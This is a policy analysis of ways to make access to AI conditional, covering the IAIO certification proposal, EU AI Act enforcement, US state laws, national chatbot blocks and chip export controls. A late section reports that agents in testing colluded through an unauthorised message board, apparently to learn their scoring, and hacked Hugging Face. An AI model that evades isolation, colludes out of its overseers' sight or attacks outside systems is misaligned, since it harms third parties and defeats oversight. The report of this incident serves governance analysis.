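The plan takes from aviation the separation between ICAO's audits and the restrictions that individual countries impose. The proposed penalty is harsher than the American one, since a Category 2 rating only freezes services at their existing level, while the IAIO's members would stop imports altogether. It is closer to an EU ban on all of a country's airlines.

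The third model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering and which later took on terrorist financing. Its evaluators check a country's laws against 40 recommendations and judge whether its system achieves 11 practical outcomes. A country with serious weaknesses that has agreed to correct them goes on the "grey list". For the few countries on the "black list", such as North Korea, the FATF calls on governments to apply extra checks or stronger countermeasures.

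There is some evidence that banks and investors pull back from grey-listed countries, even though the FATF cannot fine anyone and grey-listing does not oblige banks to stop doing business with a country. In a 2016 study of international payments, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, though they sent as many as before. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The FATF often lists countries whose institutions are already in trouble, so some of that drop might have happened anyway. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime in line with the FATF's rules, which she attributed partly to pressure from banks and investors.

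Banks have their own reason to respond when the FATF lists a country, because regulators can fine them heavily for handling criminal money. A company that bought an AI model from an uncertified country would face no such risk unless its own government made it liable. The IAIO would therefore probably need trade bans to achieve what the FATF can often achieve by listing a country.

Trager and colleagues cited the success of the older regimes as a sign that theirs was feasible. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but they acknowledged that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. They also noted that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in traffic. Aircraft improved so much over those 75 years, however, that the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of ICAO's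 audits. To support enforcement through trade law, they cited Hoffman and colleagues' review of treaties, although the review found that treaties whose subject is trade or finance tend to work.

### When a developer would gain by complying

The plan depends on participating countries buying enough AI to make compliance worthwhile. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year and a profit margin of 30%, and that meeting the standards would cost it $0.5 billion a year. If it does not meet them, it loses its sales in the participating countries and 30 cents of profit on each dollar of those sales. It therefore gains by complying if those countries supply more than about $1.67 billion of its revenue, or 8%, because the profit it would lose is then greater than the cost of meeting the standards.

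Compliance may also delay new models while competitors release theirs. If the delay costs a tenth of the developer's total profit, or $0.6 billion, the total cost of compliance is $1.1 billion, and the threshold rises to about 18%. Different assumptions would change the result considerably.

| Invented assumptions | Share of revenue at which complying pays |
|---|---|
| Compliance costs $0.5 billion | 8% |
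| Compliance also costs a tenth of total profit through delay | 18% |
| As above, but a developer that breaks the rules keeps half its sales in participating countries | 37% |
| Delay as in the second row, but each lost dollar of sales costs 60 cents of profit | 9% |

The last row may be the most realistic for AI. Developers spend much of their money on training models, and training costs the same however many countries buy the result, so losing a market saves them little money.

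The calculation treats compliance as the company's choice, but the IAIO would certify countries. A careful developer could not qualify by itself if its government's oversight was lax. It would have to persuade the government to change the law, or move. The threshold shows when it would have a commercial reason to try. A government that sees advanced AI as a military advantage might refuse even if all its developers wanted to comply.

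### Scott Barrett on tipping

In his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett argued that a treaty can "tip". Countries do better by staying out until participation reaches a certain level, after which they do better by joining. Once a treaty reaches that level, it can grow without further pressure.

His examples include the tanker equipment rules that Mitchell studied. As more ports required segregated ballast tanks, a tanker without them became harder to use, and more countries had reason to accept the standard. Another example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, whose members banned trade with non-members in chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol could take effect only after countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so no country risked restricting trade almost alone.

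The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that governments follow the commercial interests of their leading developers. Developer A gains by complying if participating countries supply at least 8% of its revenue, and developer B if they supply at least 18%. The founding members supply 12% of each company's revenue, so A's home country joins and B's does not. Under strong enforcement, A's country must then impose the same conditions on its own imports. If it supplies 10% of B's revenue, the participating countries now supply 22%, and B's country joins too. Under basic enforcement, A's country might join without restricting anything, and B's would stay out.

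With the same numbers, a cascade could start if a founder that supplies 5% of each company's revenue leaves. B's share then falls to 17%, which gives its country reason to leave. Once B's country is gone, the remaining founders supply only 7% of A's revenue, so A's country has reason to leave as well.

Barrett stressed that a threat to restrict trade has to be credible, so members must be willing to carry it out. This was easier for members of the Montreal Protocol, because companies were developing substitutes for the banned chemicals and a member could manage without imports. A country whose hospitals and banks relied on one foreign AI model would find it much harder to cut off the supplier.

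### No agreed standard

When European ports began to coordinate their inspections in 1982, they could check ships against the IMO's existing conventions. There is no comparably detailed set of AI rules that most governments accept. If an IAIO started certifying countries now, it might end up testing whether they had copied its founding members' laws.

The 2023 plan allows for this by making certification wait until governments agree on minimum standards. There has been some movement since then. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation on the problem. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that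 every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and called for systems of evaluation and verification.

A narrow standard would be easier to agree on and harder to use as an excuse for protecting local companies. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But a certifier would need to know which test results should stop a release, and governments that agree to test for dangerous abilities can still disagree about that.

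### AI inside other goods

Under the plan's import rule, members would require that any AI used to develop a product came from a certified country, even if the product itself contains no AI. For example, a car would break the rule if an engineer had used a model from an uncertified country to design its brakes, though the finished car would look the same as one that complied.

Trager and colleagues pointed to the timber trade, where a certification scheme tracks wood from the forest to the shop because nobody can tell certified and uncertified planks apart. They suggested that digital marks could do something similar for AI, but accepted that controls would have to develop further to cope with software, which can be copied across a border without passing through customs.

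The Montreal Protocol is a discouraging precedent. Its members banned imports of ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members and later restricted products that contained them, such as refrigerators. In 1993 they decided that it was not feasible to restrict products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards washed in a solvent. Products that were designed using AI but don't contain it pose the same kind of problem.

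The members could limit the rule to AI that companies sell directly, such as access to a model over the internet. A government can find a large supplier's customers, contracts and bank accounts. The narrower rule would leave out many imported goods, but direct sales may bring in most of a developer's revenue, and the calculation above depends only on revenue.

### The countries that host the leading developers

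Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its data on AI supercomputers and China 15%. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the reported Chinese figure, which leaves out much state-directed funding.

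If either country refused certification, the members would have to give up some of the best AI available or abandon their rule. The host country could also retaliate, as governments did over the EU's carbon charges for airlines. Anton Leicht, a critic of such schemes, expects such retaliation whenever rules become a real burden. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that American developers can enlist their government and use their economic weight to avoid European requirements. He adds that such rules work best when they attract little political attention, which is no longer the case for AI.

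The proposal's main answer is to give the leading countries a stake in the organisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the IAIO could do the same for AI. Host countries might also want the scheme because, for example, an American government that accepted strict rules at home would not want its companies to lose business to foreign rivals under looser rules.

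A board seat could persuade a host country that already wants to regulate its developers. It is a small reward for a country that does not want to, and it would give an opponent of regulation a say in setting the standards. The researchers also recognised that the major powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation.

### Protecting technical secrets

An inspector who examines a leading developer may learn how to build its models. Rival governments could use the IAIO to obtain those methods, as some are believed to have done with nuclear technology through the IAEA. The proposal would certify governments rather than companies partly to avoid this. Each national regulator would inspect its own country's companies and tell the IAIO only how its oversight system works.

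The standards might still reveal technical secrets. If a developer found an algorithm that needed a tenth of the usual computing power, the training threshold ought to fall, but explaining why would alert competitors. Trager and colleagues suggested that a country could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons, or brief a few trusted officials, as countries do when they share intelligence with the IAEA. They expected governments to withhold some useful information anyway.

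Keeping the IAIO away from the companies also makes certification less reliable, because it would learn about the most dangerous projects only from governments that may profit from them. American aviation assessors can at least check a foreign authority's records themselves. The IAIO could ask to watch a regulator at work, but a government might object that even this revealed too much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly questions whether anyone could verify stricter agreements and whether states would accept the monitoring needed.

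### Whether trade law would allow it

In an appendix to their report, Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions appear compatible with WTO rules. They assume that those rules cover AI, though they note that this is debatable. Members could rely on the exceptions for protecting life and health or for national security.

A restriction under the health exceptions would have to pass a necessity test. WTO panels consider how important the aim is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how much it limits trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The researchers were confident that the aim was important. They thought the contribution and the alternatives would depend on how governments designed the controls, but that effective controls based on agreed standards would probably pass.

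The alternatives may be a bigger difficulty than this suggests, because governments could instead admit any company that met the standard, whatever its home country. In *US–Shrimp*, the Appellate Body faulted the United States partly for barring shrimp caught with approved turtle-safe methods simply because the boats fished in an uncertified country's waters. A careful AI developer in an uncertified country could make the same complaint. IAIO members could reply that they cannot judge from abroad how a company trained its model, but they would have a stronger legal position if they let individual companies prove that they meet the standard, as the EU does with airlines.

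The trade rules that apply also depend on how a company sells its AI. The agreement on technical requirements, which favors international standards, covers only goods. Access to a model over the internet is more likely to count as a service, and each country's obligations on services depend partly on which markets it has promised to open to foreigners.

The IAIO's standards might also fail to count as international if the founders restricted membership. In a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to recognise a body's standards as international because countries could join it only by invitation. A small group of countries could start the IAIO, but it should let any country apply to join.

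### Treaty drafts with trade penalties

Several proposals from 2025 onwards keep the trade restrictions but would set stricter limits on AI development than the 2023 plan, which would let companies go on building advanced AI under supervision. Some of these later proposals would stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers such AI an extinction risk. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and some kinds of research. The coalition would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement, and could escalate to diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. MIRI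 argues that the coalition would not need every country to join, because it could rely on its control of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing.

A related treaty draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would also let members buy chips and deny them to everyone else. Its notes on chips, in *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, address a loophole that the 2023 plan left largely open. A country could join, build up its own chip industry with other members' equipment, and then withdraw. Chips last only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer. The draft therefore presumes approval for chip sales between members, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment.

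*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a less sweeping proposal, in which countries that control the chip supply would refuse to sell advanced chips to "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers by leaving them unregulated. A compute haven would be the AI equivalent of a lenient ship registry, but while a registry needs little more than an office, the haven would need a continuing supply of foreign hardware.

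### Coalitions without the superpowers

The most ambitious plan for other countries comes from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement that could start without the United States or China. Members would restrict imports of AI services from non-members and exports of AI hardware and software to them. Penalties would rise in steps agreed beforehand, from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation, and all members would apply each step together. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

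The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia would easily meet the first condition, but they have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join. After that, the plan relies on each new member raising the economic cost of staying outside, until even the superpowers would prefer to join.

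The penalties may be this severe because of what compliance would cost a developer. A developer can meet a safety standard at limited cost and keep selling. If it must instead give up its most advanced work, it may lose most of the profit it hopes to make, and the threat of a moderate loss of sales would not persuade it to comply. Even according to the plan, full isolation might fail against a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach.

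Leicht praises the plan's honesty about what it would take to stop the superpowers, but considers it infeasible because the members would have very different politics and any that defected could expect great rewards, such as better access to American AI. He wants these countries to use their limited influence to protect themselves from the misuse of AI and its economic effects. He accepts that those important to the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

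Others want middle powers to cooperate without going so far. At a 2026 summit in India, Eileen Donahoe argued that these countries could shape AI safety by pooling resources, using their market influence and creating new kinds of regulation (Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*). Policy specialists who met in Ottawa wanted a coalition on safety rules, perhaps led by Canada, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* recommends that such countries pool computing power and talent to build their own competitive models. Having this alternative could make a threat to refuse foreign AI more credible.

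### What governments were saying in autumn 2026

Governments have taken up parts of this agenda, mostly without the trade penalties. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. By October more than 30 countries, mostly European, had signed. This body could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI reached certain capability levels. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supported the testing but doubted the need for a single institution. He preferred a network of expert bodies like those that run the internet, because too few public institutions can yet test a frontier model without the developer's help.

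At the UN General Assembly that month, Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported slowing frontier development but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). A certification scheme would raise the same concern, particularly if rich countries wrote the standards and withheld chips from poor countries that could not meet them. The IAIO's offer to monitor companies for small countries would address only part of that concern.

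The United States opposes anything like the IAIO. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the US delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". However, the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

The US government has been willing to attach conditions to access, but not conditions about safety. In August 2026 it was preparing to tell 35 countries that had signed up to its AI initiatives that they could not also join China's rival framework (Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*). Under a draft letter seen by Reuters, a country that joined both would be excluded from the American-led coalition (Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*), regardless of how well it regulated AI.

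## Where access to AI is already conditional

Several governments already control who may sell an AI service, offer it to users or buy the chips to build it, though none yet certifies other countries' AI oversight. The European Union can order a company to withdraw a model from its market. Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia have cut off access to chatbots and, in most cases, restored it after the companies made changes. The United States licenses exports of advanced chips. Only some of these conditions concern safety, and none covers everything a dangerous model might do.

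### What the EU requires of a model on its market

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. A provider based outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative in the EU before it starts selling there.

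The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that all providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, protect them against theft, report serious incidents and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and the use of models to help develop biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

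An AI provider assesses its own model and puts it on sale without prior authorisation, whereas a foreign airline needs authorisation before it enters the market. The Commission may check the model later.

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act delayed some rules but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The text on EUR-Lex gives the new dates for "high-risk" systems, meaning products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices.

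| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
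| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Some high-risk systems will have to pass an outside assessment before they can enter the market. The company selling the system will pay the assessor, much as shipowners pay classification societies.

### Testing and withdrawing a model

The Commission's AI Office can demand information from a provider and evaluate its model, or appoint outside experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the model's source code, its weights (the trained numbers that determine how it behaves), and as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. A provider that saw the tests might train the model to pass them.

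When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. This should reduce the kind of conflict of interest that affects ship surveys.

If a provider breaks the rules or its model poses a serious risk, the European Commission can require changes or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (*Article 93*). These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*Article 101*). It can impose the same fine on a provider that refuses to give it information or access to a model.

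For the hypothetical developer in the previous section, with revenue of $20 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $600 million. Suppose the EU supplies 20% of that revenue and each lost dollar of sales costs 60 cents of profit. A year without EU sales would then cost $2.4 billion in profit, four times the maximum fine. Withdrawal is therefore the stronger threat, but European businesses that rely on the model would also lose access to it.

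The Commission's power most like detention is its power to order a provider to keep a model off the market. In urgent cases, it can do this before opening formal proceedings if the provider appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

A provider can settle a case by promising to reduce the risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation without a formal finding against them by changing their conduct. The Commission can make the promises binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them. But Article 93 does not say what a company must do to bring a withdrawn model back, whereas a port inspector tells the shipowner which faults to repair.

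The simplest way to avoid the rules is not to sell in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld models that handle images as well as text, blaming unpredictable European regulation, although that dispute was mainly about data protection.

### The first four months of enforcement

Just before the Commission gained its powers, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic said on 31 July that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). The Commission was already talking to both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

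On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions.

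The Commission then became more outspoken. In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

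In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or the withdrawal of any model, but the threat may still be credible. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail. Four months is also a short time for an investigation of this kind.

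Staffing is a more lasting worry. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and they dealt with companies that employ thousands of specialists. The EU has since begun to expand the office. The most demanding duties currently depend on the companies' own declarations. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the EU to build the capacity to check what companies say about their computing power and test results.

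### American state laws that reach other developers

California, New York and Illinois also regulate large AI developers, and having headquarters elsewhere does not exempt a company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, though most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

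A French or Chinese developer that exceeded the thresholds and offered its model to people in these states would therefore probably fall under their laws, though it might dispute a state's jurisdiction in court. States can set sales conditions that affect production elsewhere. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs raised in very tight confinement, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

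But the AI laws rely mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, though they do not have to pass an inspection before they can sell. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as a first for a US state.

New York came closer to controlling access. Its 2025 bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. The amended law sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in in less than half an hour. Such a company is more likely to comply because of its reputation, the risk of lawsuits or the attention of other regulators than because of the penalty.

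### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's case against ChatGPT in 2023 followed much the same steps as a ship detention. On 30 March the country's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It said OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, had not told people what it was doing, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

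On 11 April the authority set out its terms for ending the restriction. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to:

- publish a clear notice about how it used personal data
- rely on consent or "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training, not on its contract with users
- give people, including those who did not use ChatGPT, ways to correct or delete false information about them and to object to the use of their data
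- ask users in Italy to confirm their age

OpenAI added privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of data in training, and an age question. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after going offline. The authority gave OpenAI more time for harder changes. OpenAI had to submit a plan for proper age checks by the end of May and have them in place by the end of September. Similarly, a port can release a ship with a minor fault that the crew must repair later.

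The authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, which OpenAI challenged in court.

The block was easy to get around. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, increased, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. Part of the recovery probably came from people who had found a way past the block.

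DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, responded differently in January 2025. When the Garante asked what data it collected and where it stored them, the companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. A regulator can't agree terms for a company's return if the company won't discuss them.

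DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where it suspended new downloads in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns. It resumed them in April after publishing a privacy policy in Korean and changing how it handled data. It later cooperated with a different Italian regulator, the competition authority, which closed a case in January 2026 after DeepSeek agreed to warn users more clearly that its answers might be false.

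### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards. The companies replied mainly by pointing to their user reporting tools, so victims would have had to find the images first. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same the next day.

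X had already limited image generation in public posts to paying subscribers, but this did not solve the problem. In mid-January it said that it had stopped Grok on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal.

Malaysia lifted its 12-day block on 23 January, after X reported further safety measures, and said it would continue to monitor the service. Indonesia ended its 22-day block on 1 February on the basis of written commitments from X, and warned that it would block Grok again if it found new violations. Such blocks stop most casual users but not those who use a VPN.

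The two governments also had limited proof that the repairs worked. Reuters reporters tested Grok in late January, after Malaysia had restored access, and still obtained sexualised images in most of their attempts, even after telling the chatbot that the people in the photographs had not consented. The reporters were in other countries, so Grok may have behaved differently in Malaysia. A regulator could check for itself, as port inspectors do, by testing the chatbot with forbidden requests before lifting a block.

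Both governments could act quickly because the images were publicly visible and plainly harmful. Regulators would find it much harder to show that a chatbot gives dangerous help to a skilled hacker. They would also face more opposition if they blocked a service that businesses depend on, whereas few companies needed Grok's image editor.

The EU has since chosen a general rule for this problem. Its ban on such systems was due to take effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

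### Licences for chips and cloud computing

Advanced chips are physical goods made by a few manufacturers, so an exporting country can withhold them much more easily than software. The United States has required licences for exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Officials generally refused licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 until January 2026, when they began to consider applications case by case, under conditions that serve several purposes.

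| Condition for selling H200-class chips to China | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| The buyer checks its customers and prevents unauthorised remote use | Security |
| The chips do not go to military or intelligence users | Security |
| An independent US laboratory confirms the chips' performance | Checking that the chips meet the licence terms |
| US customers do not have to wait longer for their own chips | Protecting US industry |
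| Sales to China do not exceed half of the volume sold to US customers | Keeping a US lead |

A separate 25% tariff on these chips as they pass through the United States raises revenue. None of the conditions requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or have a safety plan. A reckless developer could qualify if it had good customer records, and military links would disqualify even a careful one.

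Licences for other countries combine security and foreign policy too. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The Emirates had also promised large investments in American data centres. President Trump had threatened to restrict chip exports to countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered unfair to American companies. A government that enforces its own AI rules could therefore put its chip supply at risk.

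Unlike the operator of a detained ship, an applicant who is denied a licence gets no list of things to fix. Officials can deny a licence on broad national security grounds. A company on the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign buyers, can be removed only if all the agencies on the responsible committee agree.

The licensing system could still include safety conditions, since exporters and officials already look at who will use the chips. The Biden administration took a small step in this direction in January 2025 with a rule that would have required large foreign data centres to protect the weights of advanced models from theft. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

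### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling is a serious weakness of these controls, although nobody knows how many chips get through. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on scattered news reports, court records and sellers' advertisements.

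Criminal cases give firmer evidence, though about smaller numbers. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 they charged three people over a much larger alleged scheme to send American servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the group set up thousands of dummy servers to convince inspectors that the real ones had never left. Inspectors who run a program on each machine are much harder to fool this way than inspectors who only count boxes.

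A developer can also rent chips abroad instead of importing them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so that their company could train a model on servers there. US export rules have mostly covered the shipment of chips, not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let officials control remote access as well.

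Cloud companies could do much of the checking, because they know who pays for large amounts of computing. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training very powerful models, but it left office without adopting the rule. Even a strict American rule would not cover data centres run by companies from other countries, so it would work best if several governments adopted the same one.

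Export controls also give the United States no influence over a developer that can do without its chips. In 2025, partly to help domestic chipmakers, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

### Models that anyone can copy

None of these controls works well on an open-weight model after its release. Anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computers, so thousands of people may already have the same model, whereas a detained ship can only be in one port. If the Commission recalled such a model, the developer could remove it from its website and large hosting platforms could delete their copies, but the copies on private machines would remain.

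Italy's order against DeepSeek applied to the company's own service, which sends users' questions to its servers. Italians could still download DeepSeek's R1 model, or use it through an American company that hosted it. The order still solved much of the privacy problem, because people who used the model in these ways did not send their data to DeepSeek. It would not have helped if the authority had been worried about what the model itself could do, because the model was still available.

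A user can also retrain an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to answer questions on topics censored in China. Someone else could use similar methods to remove safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. A check on the original model is therefore weak evidence about altered copies.

The AI Act exempts many open-weight models from some paperwork, but providers of the most advanced ones have the same safety duties as providers of equally advanced closed models. This makes sense, because the only effective time to check an open-weight model is before its release. But the Commission does not routinely check models at that stage, and a developer with no business in Europe has little to fear from a fine.

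Governments can still regulate companies that host open-weight models or build products on them. This would cover most ordinary users, who want a convenient service rather than model files they have to run themselves. It would miss the few people who have their own hardware and a reason to hide what they are doing, and they may be the most dangerous users.

### Harm before a model goes on sale

A model that a laboratory uses only internally can cause damage outside the laboratory without being offered for sale, much as a tanker can damage a coast it passes without calling at port. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are models that can carry out long tasks by themselves, when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

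In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the evaluation.

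The agents were still in testing, so no condition of sale could have stopped this, and an inspection before release would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers such a case. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, a company could test an extremely dangerous model for months before its main duties began.

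However, a company must notify the Commission while it is still developing an advanced model, which would make little sense if the Act applied only after release. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell advanced models in the EU already, and the Commission can ask how they manage the risks of those models. Whether the Act covers a model in testing may depend on whether that model counts as a new product or as another version of one already on sale. Legal experts disagree about the Act's reach, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiry as a test of this question.

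The American state laws go slightly further. California requires large developers to send officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Huxiu commentary notes that the Illinois law also regulates development, although the main disclosure duties in these laws still begin when a company deploys a model. An independent auditor might notice poor isolation during testing, but an annual visit could easily come too late.

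The commentary also cites an investigation by security experts, who found that OpenAI staff saw unusual communication between agents as early as May and let the training continue. If so, an inspector with the right to enter the laboratory and stop a test might have prevented the attack. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office enter business premises in the EU when it investigates certain AI products, but most leading laboratories are in the United States. The government with authority over a laboratory can best inspect it, just as a flag state can act against a ship that never visits a foreign port.

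### Comparison with ship detention and airline bans

Port inspectors can hold a ship and check its repairs before it leaves. Controls on AI usually provide only one of these powers. For example, officials can block a service in a day but may have to take the company's word that it has fixed the problem.

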